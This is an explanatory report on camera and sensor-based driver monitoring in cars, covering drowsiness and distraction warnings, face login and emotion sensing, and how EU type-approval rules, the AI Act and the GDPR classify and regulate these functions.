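# Biometric and emotion-sensing systems in vehicles under the EU AI Act and the GDPR

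## The sensors in the cabin and the laws that cover them

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is awake and paying attention. Many use a small camera that faces the driver. Others analyse the driver's steering, and some carmakers add radar, microphones or sensors that touch the skin. For years these systems were an optional extra on expensive cars, but EU law now requires drowsiness and distraction warnings in almost every new car, van, bus and lorry.

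With different software, the camera that watches for closing eyes can also recognise the driver or estimate whether that person is angry, bored or stressed. Three bodies of EU law apply to these cameras. Type approval, the official approval a vehicle model needs before its maker may sell it in the EU, sets out what the compulsory warnings must do. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, governs the handling of information about identifiable people, including pictures of a driver's face. Legislators wrote these laws at different times and for different purposes, and they classify the functions of a cabin camera differently.

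### From a face to a warning

The camera usually sits on the steering column, in the instrument panel or near the mirror. Small lamps beside it shine near-infrared light on the driver's face. The camera detects this light but the driver cannot see it, so the system also works at night. Software looks for a face in each image, places markers at the corners of the eyes, along the lids and around the nose and mouth, and follows them from one image to the next.

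The software derives eyelid opening, head pose and gaze from the markers. Eyelid opening is the gap between the upper and lower lid, which the software compares with the same driver's fully open eye. Head pose is the direction the head points, which the software can work out because the markers shift relative to one another in a predictable way when the head turns or drops. Gaze requires an extra step because a driver can look down without moving the head. The infrared lamp leaves a bright reflection on the cornea, and the software calculates where the eye is pointing from the offset between that reflection and the centre of the pupil.

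People blink, so a single image of shut eyes is little evidence that a driver is tired, and the software instead tracks the eyes over time. One common measure, PERCLOS (short for percentage of eyelid closure), is the share of a period, often a minute, during which the lids cover at least 80 per cent of the pupil. If the lids do so for nine seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 15 per cent. As a driver tires, PERCLOS tends to rise and individual blinks tend to last longer.

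A system can also detect drowsiness from the car's movement, without a sensor that watches the driver. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (European Commission, 2021), which sets the technical rules for drowsiness warnings, lists two signs. A drowsy driver makes fewer tiny steering corrections than an alert driver and more large, fast ones. The car's position in its lane also varies more.

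Electrodes in the steering wheel or a wristband can pick up the heartbeat, and some cameras can estimate pulse from faint changes in the skin. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echo to detect the small chest movements caused by breathing and heartbeat. A microphone records the pitch, loudness and pace of speech. Each of these signals can have several causes. A fast pulse may come from stress, a hot cabin or a run across the car park, so developers usually combine several signals.

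To turn such measurements into a drowsiness warning, the system learns how the driver normally drives, compares the last few minutes with that baseline, and estimates the driver's sleepiness. It sounds an alarm when the estimate crosses a threshold. The Commission's rules set the threshold on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("fighting sleep"). The system must warn at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may already warn at level 7. The manufacturer uses the scale in advance to measure sleepiness in at least ten test participants and check whether the system warned them. On the road, the warning may grow more insistent until the driver reacts, and steadier driving can count as a reaction.

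A distraction warning involves less inference and mainly times the driver's gaze. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) divide the driver's field of view into areas, starting from a fixed reference point where the driver's eyes should be. The warning covers the area more than 30 degrees below that point, which includes the lap, the footwell, the gear lever and much of the centre console. The windscreen and windows, plus a ten-degree margin around them, do not count, and by default neither does a zone towards the roof and the far sides of the cabin. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn once the driver has looked into the low area for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. In declared difficult conditions, the carmaker may add 1.5 seconds to either limit.

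A car travels almost 50 metres in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h. The same 3.5-second limit applies at 130 km/h, where the car travels about 126 metres. The count continues through very short changes of gaze, so a driver cannot reset it by glancing up and straight back down. The carmaker sets the longest change of gaze that the system ignores, which must be at least 50 milliseconds. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both.

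### The same signals, other uses

Face login uses the same image and markers as the drowsiness software, but instead of measuring the eyelids it converts the whole face into a list of numbers called a template. A person's template comes out nearly the same each time and clearly different from anyone else's. The driver enrols once and the car stores the template. At each later start, the car computes a new template and accepts the driver if the distance between the two is small enough. It can then set the seat and mirrors or open that driver's account.

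Another branch of the software estimates mood by tracking the brows, cheeks and mouth. A model trained on labelled examples then assigns a label such as "happy" or "angry", or a score for how tense the person seems. The model can also use voice and pulse data. The hardware does not have to change, so a carmaker can in principle add a face login or a mood function to a car with a software update.

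Developers are already combining these functions. Biometric Update's *New EU vehicle safety rules create tailwind for biometric driver monitoring*, a trade-press report from July 2026, describes the Spanish start-up Mettis AI, which uses face recognition in fleet vehicles to match driving data to the right driver. It also mentions research teams in Australia and the UK working on face-based systems that would detect fatigue, emotional state and blood alcohol together, and carmakers exploring radar that senses mood. Smart Eye, whose monitoring technology Volvo, Nissan and BMW use, bought a competitor in 2026 to combine distraction, drowsiness and intoxication detection in one system.

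An example car makes the legal questions easier to follow. It has one infrared camera, on the steering column, and the camera serves four functions:

- **Drowsiness warning.** The software measures eyelid closure, adds it to the steering and lane data, and warns the driver.
- **Face login.** The car recognises the driver and loads that person's settings.
- **Mood-based lighting.** The software estimates the driver's mood from the face and changes the colour of the cabin lights to suit.
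- **Stress score.** When a company runs the car as part of its fleet, the software sends a daily figure for each driver's stress to the fleet manager.

The compulsory distraction warning uses the same camera. A parcel courier, who did not choose the car, gets all of its features, including a stress score that a private buyer does not get.

### The compulsory warnings and their dates

The European Union's vehicle safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), makes both warnings compulsory in passenger and goods vehicles of every size. It defines the drowsiness warning as a system that assesses alertness "through vehicle systems analysis", which is why the Commission based its rules on steering and lane position. Carmakers may add physiological measurements such as eyelid closure as a secondary source, but the system has to work without biometric information. The regulation defines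 the distraction warning more loosely, as a system that helps drivers keep paying attention to traffic and warns them when they are distracted.

The mandate is meant to reduce crashes. According to the European Commission's drowsiness act, fatigue is a factor in 10 to 25 per cent of road crashes in the Union. For distraction, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023), later published as 2023/2590, cites a range of 10 to 30 per cent and describes such figures as probable underestimates.

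Each mandate took effect in two steps. First, authorities had to refuse approval to any new vehicle type (a new model) that lacked the warning. Two years later, they also had to refuse registration to any new vehicle that lacked it, even if the model was older.

- Drowsiness warning: new types from 6 July 2022, all new vehicles from 7 July 2024.
- Distraction warning: new types from 7 July 2024, all new vehicles from 7 July 2026.

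A car that left the showroom in 2023 may therefore have neither, and its owner has no duty to fit one.

The drowsiness act exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 70 km/h, and in other vehicles the system switches itself on above that speed. The European Commission explains that fatigue mostly sets in on long drives at constant speed, and that frequent turning and braking in town make it hard to detect with current technology. The distraction system starts at 20 km/h. Drivers can silence the drowsiness warnings, and carmakers must let them switch off either the distraction warnings or the whole distraction system. Anything silenced or switched off normally comes back on the next time the vehicle starts.

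Neither act requires a camera. A drowsiness system can meet its requirements with steering and lane data alone, but a distraction system has to know where the driver is looking, and in practice a camera is the obvious way to find out. The European Commission's distraction annex expressly allows cameras but forbids the warning system to identify the person. It also permits extra warnings based on "additional input" about the driver's behaviour or cognitive distraction, so a carmaker may use more than how long the driver looks away. In its recitals, the Commission announced work on further requirements, for adoption by July 2027, that would cover repeated short glances and drivers whose eyes are on the road but whose minds are elsewhere. Gaze direction alone is a poor indicator of that last kind of distraction, so a system that tries to detect it has to infer more about the driver's mental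 state.

Both EU acts have also served as models for international rules. In March 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted a regulation on each warning, with 35 votes in favour and none against (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026; GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). In its decision on how to vote, the Council of the European Union noted that the UN regulations will bind the Union and influence its type-approval law, so future changes to the warnings may well start at the Forum.

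### The AI Act's tiers and roles

The two mandates cover only the warnings. The main legal questions about the face login, the lighting and the stress score fall under the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act applies to "AI systems", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as machine-based systems with some autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A trained model that turns a face into a mood label fits that definition, but a simple timer that suggests a break after two hours probably does not.

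The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk:

- **Prohibited.** The Act bans nine practices outright. One of them is emotion recognition in workplaces and in education.
- **High-risk.** These systems are legal, but they carry heavy duties: risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale.
- **Transparency duties.** Here people must learn that AI is involved. The law firm CMS gives the chatbot as its example, and the duty also covers emotion recognition.
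- **The rest.** Other systems carry almost no duties under the Act, though firms must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

A system can fall under more than one risk level in the AI Act. For example, an emotion recognition system used outside work and school is high-risk and is also subject to a transparency duty.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, including emotion recognition. The Bird & Bird article *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes the definition of such a system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of them (roughly, a part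 that protects people or whose failure endangers them). Vehicle type approval is in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section.

Duties also depend on a company's role. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes the two main roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For the example car, the provider is normally the carmaker, and the parcel company that receives the stress scores is a deployer. A private owner driving to the beach is neither, because that use is personal.

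The Act takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

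The AI Omnibus's ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material is an exception to the first row and has applied since 2 December 2026. Without the amendment, the Annex III duties would have started on 2 August 2026. The European Union justified the delay mainly by citing the lack of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, and published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. In December 2026, a carmaker already has to comply with the prohibitions and the transparency duties, but the high-risk duties for a mood function are still a year away.

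### The GDPR in the cabin

Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two narrow provisions, one on correcting bias and one on supervised test environments. A system that meets every duty in the AI Act can therefore still break the GDPR.

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and it has most of the duties. If the parcel company decides to collect stress scores and what to do with them, it is a controller. If the carmaker copies cabin images to its own servers to improve its software, it is the controller for that purpose. These roles only partly overlap with those in the AI Act, and a company can be a provider under the AI Act without handling any personal data.

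A controller needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 GDPR to process personal data. They include consent, the performance of a contract, a legal obligation and the controller's legitimate interests, where the interests of the person concerned do not outweigh them. Each purpose needs its own basis, so a legal duty to install a drowsiness warning system does not by itself justify using the system's images for mood lighting.

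Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to special categories of data, which include health data and biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. Processing them is unlawful unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, as personal data from the technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits, and does not require that the data identify anyone (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). The measurements behind the mood lighting can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act without being special category data under the GDPR.

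### What recitals and guidelines count for

Much of the argument over cabin sensing depends on non-binding texts. The articles and annexes of an EU regulation are binding law in every member state, as are those of a delegated regulation such as the drowsiness act. The numbered recitals at the start explain the legislator's reasons. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own or override an article. For example, the Commission's plan to widen the distraction requirements by July 2027 is in a recital, so carmakers do not have to comply with it until the Commission adopts a rule.

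Commission guidelines rank lower still. They set out how the Commission interprets the law, and they carry weight in practice because companies plan around them and national authorities tend to follow them. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not legally binding and that the Commission will update them when necessary. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final say and may read an article differently. This difference in rank matters for drivers because the AI Act's statement that fatigue is not an emotion appears only in recital 18, not in an article.

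## Four views of which rules should govern cabin sensing

All three bodies of law apply to the example car, but people disagree about which should be the main one. Carmakers and their suppliers would regulate the whole car under vehicle law. Some academics want the AI Act to apply directly to emotion sensing. A third view, seldom stated outright, is that the GDPR already does most of the regulating. Rights groups would ban emotion recognition altogether.

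### Leave it to type approval

The industry bases its case on the type approval that every new car model already needs. CLEPA (2025), the association of European car suppliers, wants lawmakers to put any technical requirements for high-risk AI into vehicle law. It says certification, testing and market surveillance "should not be duplicated", because a second regime would add costs and paperwork and might contradict the first. The argument predates the AI Act. CLEPA's text starts from the Commission's white paper of February 2020, and Connected Automated Driving's *Artificial intelligence in the automobile industry* records that ACEA, the association of Europe's large vehicle makers, also prepared recommendations before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

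This case is strong for the compulsory warnings. Vehicle law gives engineers exact time limits for the distraction warning and a set test for the drowsiness warning. The AI Act's high-risk articles cover uses as different as exam scoring and border control, so they require risk management and appropriate accuracy in general terms, without setting time limits. An engineer who meets the vehicle rules gains little from proving the same thing again in another format.

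The rules could also contradict each other. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. The vehicle safety regulation forbids the warning systems to record continuously, requires them to delete data immediately after processing, and bars third parties from accessing the data. A carmaker could probably satisfy both by logging only that a warning sounded, but it would have to work this out itself, and two authorities might disagree on whether the solution complies.

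The German carmakers' association VDA (2023) took the same position while the EU institutions were negotiating the Act. It supported the clause, now Article 2(2), that keeps type-approved vehicles largely outside the Act's direct scope. But it conceded that the EU would still have to carry the Act's requirements over into vehicle law, and expected this to take a lot of work.

Other industries have since asked for the same treatment. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, explains that makers of medical devices and machinery had to meet the AI Act and their own product law in parallel, while for cars and aircraft the Act's obligations begin only once the Commission has updated the sector's law. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament backed treating all these products the same way as cars. Five days later, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) replied to critics that it was not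 asking for deregulation, because the AI requirements would be part of each sector's rules. The final AI Omnibus is more limited. According to ERTICO (2026), a public-private partnership for smart transport, it allows the Commission to adjust certain AI Act requirements where a product's own law already gives equal or better protection.

CLEPA and VDA accept that cars need some rules on high-risk AI, but they dispute which law should contain those rules and who should check compliance. They also care where the high-risk class begins. In its June 2026 *Stellungnahme zur Klassifizierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2026), VDA welcomed the Commission's draft guidelines on that question, particularly their concrete examples. But in its German lobby register entry, *Innovationsfreundliche und verhältnismäßige Anwendung bei der Klassifizierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2026), VDA asks for more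 clarification and a proportionate approach to the car industry. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports that business groups elsewhere were less content and feared the draft would cover too many systems.

The weak points are timing and scope. Until the Commission rewrites the vehicle rules, most of the AI Act's requirements for a car's safety systems do not bind carmakers. An approval authority also checks only what the vehicle rules list. In the example car, it checks the drowsiness warning, but no type-approval rule covers whether the lighting system detects the driver's mood correctly or whether a fleet manager should see a stress score at all.

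### Apply the AI Act directly

Those two functions are the best argument for applying the AI Act. Type-approval authorities assess crash safety, emissions and roadworthiness, but not whether software reads some faces less accurately than others or what an employer may learn from a driver's expression. The AI Act's drafters had such harms to fundamental rights in mind, so on this view its duties should apply to emotion sensing in cars without waiting for the Commission to change vehicle law. This argument is an interpretation of the law, and the closest published argument differs somewhat.

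McStay and Urquhart (2022) argue in *In cars (are we really safest of all?)* that emotional AI in cars should count as high-risk. McStay studies digital life at Bangor University, and Urquhart is a technology lawyer at Edinburgh. They were analysing the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Their first reason is that if a system that watches the driver fails, a distracted driver gets no warning and may crash. This danger grows with automation, because a car that hands back control at speed needs to detect whether the driver can take over. Their second reason is that anyone who combined facial readings with a modern car's paired phones, user accounts and registration data could probably single out the person in the seat. That would bring the system close to the biometric uses that the draft already listed as high-risk.

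Later changes to the text have affected both grounds. The 2021 draft imposed only a transparency duty on emotion recognition as such. The final Act names it in Annex III, so a regulator no longer has to show that the software could identify anyone. The safety ground has become harder to use because of the exception for vehicles that VDA welcomed, and because the AI Omnibus has since narrowed the term "safety component".

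High-risk status would mainly bring more openness about training data. McStay and Urquhart tried to trace where carmakers and their suppliers get the data used to train emotion-recognition systems, but the sector was too secretive for them to find out. The draft Act would have required providers to document how they collected and labelled the data, check for bias, and consider where people would use the system. McStay and Urquhart concede that other duties fit a car less well. Human oversight, for example, is hard to arrange when the person meant to oversee the system is driving.

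Consumer and labour organisations give this view more general support. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) warned in February that reopening the Act would expose consumers to unnecessary risks. The same month, AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, accused the Commission of pushing far-reaching changes through a fast procedure meant for technical ones. Both defend the Act's protections as a whole, which is not the same as arguing that emotion sensing in cars should come directly under them.

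### What thirteen experts accepted and refused

McStay and Urquhart based their paper on interviews with 13 experts between March and July 2020, which lasted about an hour on average. Five interviewees were working on P7014, a planned standard of the engineering association IEEE for machines that emulate empathy. Two held top positions at companies that sell emotion-sensing technology. The others included privacy specialists, an insurance consultant, an academic who studies driving, and an EU policymaker who had worked on the GDPR. McStay and Urquhart coded the transcripts separately, then agreed on five themes: safety, data flow, context, trust and governance.

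Most of the interviewees accepted the safety aim. Gary Burnett, the driving researcher, argued that self-driving cars that return control when they meet a problem need reliable driver monitoring, and said they might refuse to hand over to someone in a panic. He was more cautious about systems that try to improve a driver's mood, since they can also distract the driver. Seth Grimes, a consultant on emotional AI, rejected even detecting anger or drowsiness to prevent road rage and crashes: "Frankly, I think this is dumb." He saw it as a product for expensive cars, without an established market.

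The interviewees also doubted the industry's standard reassurance that the camera reads the face but the car keeps nothing, which McStay and Urquhart call "sensing not storage". Burnett expected manufacturers to want the data for product development and marketing. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy expert, put emotional data in the same class as health data and wanted none of it to leave the car without the person's positive consent. McStay and Urquhart give the example of a car that detects the start of fatigue and may suggest upbeat music. Even if the car deletes the face data at once, the music recommendation remains as a trace that the driver was tired.

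The insurance consultant Duncan Minty said that an insurer can use rough estimates to set prices for a large group but needs much better evidence to reject one person's claim. The same distinction applies to the fleet manager's stress score. Karen Bennet, who develops AI systems, thought emotion recognition from faces was not very accurate. She would "love to see it banned until it meets a certain level", but she did not support a ban because she expected the technology to advance anyway and preferred agreed measurements of quality.

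The study is good evidence of the arguments that informed people found persuasive in 2020, but it provides little evidence of how common each opinion is. The sample is small, several participants had a professional stake in the technology, and the interviews did not include drivers. A courier who cannot choose the car might want different limits. The interviews also took place two years before the first compulsory warnings, when much of the discussion was still about prototypes and plans.

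### Rely on data protection law

The doubts about data flow are a reason to turn to the GDPR. It is appealing because it covers face templates, pulse readings and logs of glances alike, as long as the data relate to an identifiable person. Lawyers can apply it without first deciding whether tiredness is an emotion or whether the lighting is a safety component.

This view, too, is largely a reading of the law. The German electrical industry association ZVEI (2025) comes nearest to stating it. Commenting on Germany's law to implement the AI Act, it points out that many high-risk systems, such as biometric ones, involve personal data, and that the GDPR then binds the controller as well, whether the company is a provider or a deployer under the AI Act. But ZVEI describes two laws that apply side by side, and does not say that the GDPR would suffice alone. *An Analysis of European Data and AI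 Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (Shahlaei and Berente, 2024), a guide for managers by two business researchers, likewise treats the GDPR as the central law against which the EU weighs its later data laws.

McStay and Urquhart note that a recital of the vehicle safety regulation also requires carmakers to handle data on drowsiness and distraction in line with the GDPR. They also cite 2020 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national data protection authorities. Under these guidelines, a seller may not bundle consent to data processing into the contract to buy or lease a car. This matters for people who borrow a car or buy it used, because they never saw the original contract.

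Carmakers are working hard to change the GDPR, which is perhaps the best evidence that it constrains them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package that accompanied the AI Omnibus. VDA's *For a strong data and industrial base* (2026) responded in March that carmakers need data on drivers' condition, gaze and reactions to develop fatigue detection and automated driving. It proposes that Article 9 cover only information that directly reveals a sensitive trait. ACEA's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), published the same month, proposes wording that would limit the article to processing that "directly aims to reveal" a trait such as a person's health. The face login in the example car would still fall under Article 9, because ACEA keeps the clause on biometric identification. Eyelid measurements that happened to reveal a sleep disorder would probably no longer be covered.

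The two associations also object to the Commission's plan to add a consent rule to the GDPR for reading data from a person's device, which they take to include a car. VDA says the industry could in some cases lose up to 80 per cent of the data relevant to developing new systems, though it shows no calculation. It also fears that a fleet operator would need consent from each driver, and wants the company's agreement to be enough. ACEA proposes exceptions for uses that benefit society, starting with road safety. It argues that these would protect people better than consent requests that they click through without reading. This argument has some merit, because a driver can learn little from a dashboard pop-up, but it is much weaker for a stress score, which may mainly benefit the employer.

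Carmakers raised similar complaints earlier, when the data protection board consulted on its guidelines for connected vehicles. Their association, ACEA, objected to giving drivers a right to delete all vehicle data, according to Just Auto's *Connected vehicles not the same as smartphones says EU auto industry*. Data on software versions and faults, for instance, are used for repairs and inspections that the law requires.

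The GDPR also has gaps. A supplier that sells mood software and never receives a driver's data is not a controller, so it has few duties towards that driver, however badly the software works. The GDPR does not apply to what people do for purely personal purposes either. McStay and Urquhart describe another gap in insurance, where a company can draw conclusions about a group from data that no longer identify anyone and then treat a new customer as a member of that group. The GDPR also fits live sensors awkwardly. Shahlaei and Berente observe that its drafters had fairly static data in mind when they required controllers to tell people about each use, whereas a car produces a continuous stream.

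### Ban it everywhere

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, wants emotion recognition banned "in all contexts" rather than regulated. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) answered a consultation by the Dutch data protection authority on the AI Act's ban on the technology at work and in education. EPIC filed the comments on 17 December 2024, some weeks before that ban took effect.

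EPIC's best-known argument is that the technology does not work, because faces do not reveal feelings reliably enough for software to read them. EPIC also argues that the systems harm privacy and autonomy even when they are accurate. People who know that a machine is judging their mood start to control their expressions, and workers do this in addition to their jobs. EPIC adds that controllers could use less invasive means to solve the problems these systems are meant to address.

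EPIC explicitly takes that last step, which is the one that matters for cars. It mentions driving as a common example of a safety use, but answers that nobody needs emotion recognition to tell whether a driver is falling asleep. Rules on driving time and breaks already deal with fatigue, and existing technology can track hours at the wheel, steering corrections and swerving. The answer is convincing for drowsiness, since the compulsory warning can already work without a camera. A distraction warning does have to follow the driver's gaze, but a system that only times glances may not be recognising emotions. If so, a full ban would have little effect on the compulsory warnings and would mostly affect functions such as the mood lighting and the stress score.

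The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has exceptions for medical or safety reasons. EPIC asks the Dutch authority to apply the ban without these exceptions or, failing that, to read them narrowly. Only the EU legislator can remove the exceptions, since they are in the article itself, but a national authority can interpret them narrowly.

Europe's data protection authorities once took a similar position. In a joint opinion on the 2021 draft of the Act, quoted by McStay and Urquhart, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it prohibited except in well-specified cases, such as some health and research uses. The campaign groups European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now also pushed for a prohibition while the Act was being negotiated. The legislators confined the ban to work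 and education. McStay and Urquhart thought that car safety systems might qualify as an exception under the authorities' proposal, so even that stricter rule could have allowed some emotion sensing of drivers.

### Where the four views part

The disagreement comes down to seven points.

1. **What counts as an emotion.** EPIC would include any system that has the effect of inferring one, whatever its maker calls it. Recital 18 leaves out fatigue. The law firm Hogan Lovells, reading the Commission's draft guidelines, warns that companies will need some care to tell whether a state they infer is an emotion or intention.
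2. **Whether the systems work.** EPIC's case is much stronger if they do not. The carmakers' case needs the warnings to prevent crashes.
3. **What a safety component is.** The AI Omnibus excludes systems that serve only the user's convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance, as ERTICO reports. This decides how much of a car's software reaches the AI Act through vehicle law.
4. **When cabin data are biometric or health data, and what makes processing them lawful.** ACEA and VDA want a narrow Article 9, while Cavoukian would treat every emotional reading as health information.
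5. **Which duties attach to emotion recognition in a car.** People who rely on the GDPR have to show that the AI Act's duties add little to it.
6. **What changes when the driver is a worker.** The workplace ban has a safety exception that EPIC would abolish, and VDA wants fleet operators to be able to agree to data access on their drivers' behalf.
7. **Who enforces the rules, and from when.** VDA complains that carmakers and suppliers already have to report incidents to data protection, market surveillance, type-approval and cybersecurity authorities.

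## When a driver's state counts as an emotion

The AI Act's workplace ban on emotion recognition and its duty to inform people already apply, so carmakers cannot wait until the high-risk duties start to decide what counts as an emotion. The decision is difficult because tiredness, stress and inattention all show in a driver's eyelids and gaze.

### What Article 3(39) requires

A system counts as an emotion recognition system under Article 3(39) of the AI Act only if it meets four conditions, which concern its purpose, the state it looks for, the person it observes and the data it uses.

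The system's purpose must be to identify or infer something. Under Article 3(12), the provider determines the purpose through its instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. If a carmaker advertises cabin lights that respond to how the driver feels, that largely settles the system's purpose, even if the manual calls the function "ambience control". According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a system identifies an emotion when it compares a face or voice directly with an emotion that developers have programmed into it. It infers an emotion when it deduces it by analysis, for example with a model trained on data. The mood software in the example car infers emotions.

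Software might instead only count a courier's frowns, leaving a manager to conclude from the count that the courier is unhappy. Bird & Bird raised this kind of case in 2024 and found no answer in the Act. The answer probably depends on the system's purpose here too. If the supplier sells the count as a way to spot unhappy staff, the system serves to infer emotions, even though a manager draws the conclusion. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement likewise does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III.

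The state must be an emotion or an intention. Recital 18 gives eleven examples, including happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction. The European Commission treats the list as open and wants a wide reading, so a supplier cannot avoid the definition by saying its system detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger. Legislators did narrow the definition, however. As Bird & Bird notes, the European Parliament had proposed adding "thoughts" and "states of mind", and another draft covered "psychological states", but none of these terms survived. The negotiators may have found them too broad, or may have thought that "emotions" already covered what mattered, so this history supports a narrow reading but does not prove it. The Act does not define "intention", and the recital's examples are all reactions to the present, whereas an intention concerns what a person will do next.

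The definition covers only individuals, although the Parliament's version also covered groups. Cabin lights that follow the general noise level therefore fall outside it. A lighting system that scores each occupant's face and averages the results probably falls within it, since the European Commission includes a concert system that screens individual spectators to judge the mood of the crowd.

Finally, the system must work from biometric data, which under the AI Act need not identify anyone. The European Commission counts gait, typing rhythm, eye tracking and heartbeat as biometric data, but not written text. The cabin camera and the electrodes in a steering wheel therefore both supply biometric data. The Commission does not mention steering movements, but they might count too, because it describes behavioural biometrics as the distinctive movements people make while performing a task.

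### The two exclusions in Recital 18

Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. It also excludes merely detecting obvious expressions, gestures or movements, such as a frown, a wave of the hand or a raised voice, unless they are used to infer an emotion.

The fatigue exclusion appears only in a recital, but it is well supported because few people would call tiredness an emotion. The recital mentions preventing accidents only as part of an example. If a fleet operator used drowsiness values to rank its drivers, the system would therefore probably still detect a physical state and fall outside the definition. The GDPR would still apply to the ranking.

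Pain and fatigue are harder to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, argues in its series *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that they also produce expressions that an observer can mistake for emotions. A driver may narrow their eyes because they are angry, tired or facing a low sun. The picture can be the same in each case, so the classification depends on what the software infers from it.

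### The Commission's car example

The European Commission first applied these rules in its February 2025 guidelines, which concern the ban at work and in education. In its view, software does not recognise emotions when it infers a professional driver's fatigue and suggests a break, or when it notices that a person is sick. It does recognise emotions when it concludes that an employee is unhappy. Two examples from education bear on distraction. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to check for forbidden notes, because tracking their gaze does not reveal an emotion. But it breaks the ban if it uses an emotion recognition system to infer students' interest and attention.

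The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026, give the example of a driver-monitoring system in a car. The system tracks the driver's posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze to detect when the driver "loses focus", which the Commission explains as drowsiness, falling asleep or sudden health problems. To prevent an accident, it then warns the driver or takes control and stops the car safely. The Commission does not class this as emotion recognition because pain and fatigue are physical states.

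The draft also gives the example of a system for testing video games. It tracks the same four signals, but uses them to measure the player's excitement, anger and frustration, so the Commission counts it as emotion recognition. Together, the two examples show that the classification depends on what a system infers from the signals rather than on which sensors it uses.

The reason given in the car example doesn't cover everything that "loses focus" can mean. A driver reading a text message has lost focus but is not tired, ill or in pain. If the bracketed text is a complete list, as its "i.e." suggests, the example covers drowsiness and illness but leaves distraction open. If "loses focus" has its ordinary meaning, the example covers distraction but gives no reason for excluding it from the definition. The Commission also never explains why the system does not detect intentions, although the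 definition covers them and a driver's gaze can reveal what the driver is about to do.

A better reason comes from the exam example, in which a system that only measures where people look does not infer an emotion. That reasoning would place the compulsory distraction warning outside the definition without treating distraction as a kind of fatigue. But the car example settles only whether the emotion recognition entry in Annex III applies, and a drowsiness warning may still be high-risk as a safety component.

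The "loses focus" example could still change, because the Commission does not appear to have adopted the final text yet. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, says the extended consultation ended on 23 July 2026 and the Commission aims to finish the text by the end of the year. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reviewed developments up to 24 November, including a meeting of the member states' AI Board, and reported no adoption. The Commission has already revised one set of draft guidelines this year. It published the final *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) found them substantially more detailed than the May version. A carmaker that relies on the "loses focus" example is relying on a draft, and even the final text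 will not be binding.

### Where individual driver states fall

| What the system detects | Emotion recognition? | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | No | Almost certain |
| Sudden illness | No | Very likely |
| Distraction, from where the driver looks | No | Very likely |
| Distraction, from signs of a wandering mind | Probably not | Open |
| Mental workload | Probably not | Open |
| Intoxication | No | Likely |
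| Stress | Yes | Very likely |
| Anger | Yes | Almost certain |
| Mood, to set the cabin lights | Yes | Very likely |
| Intended lane change, from gaze and head movement | Yes on the wording | Open |

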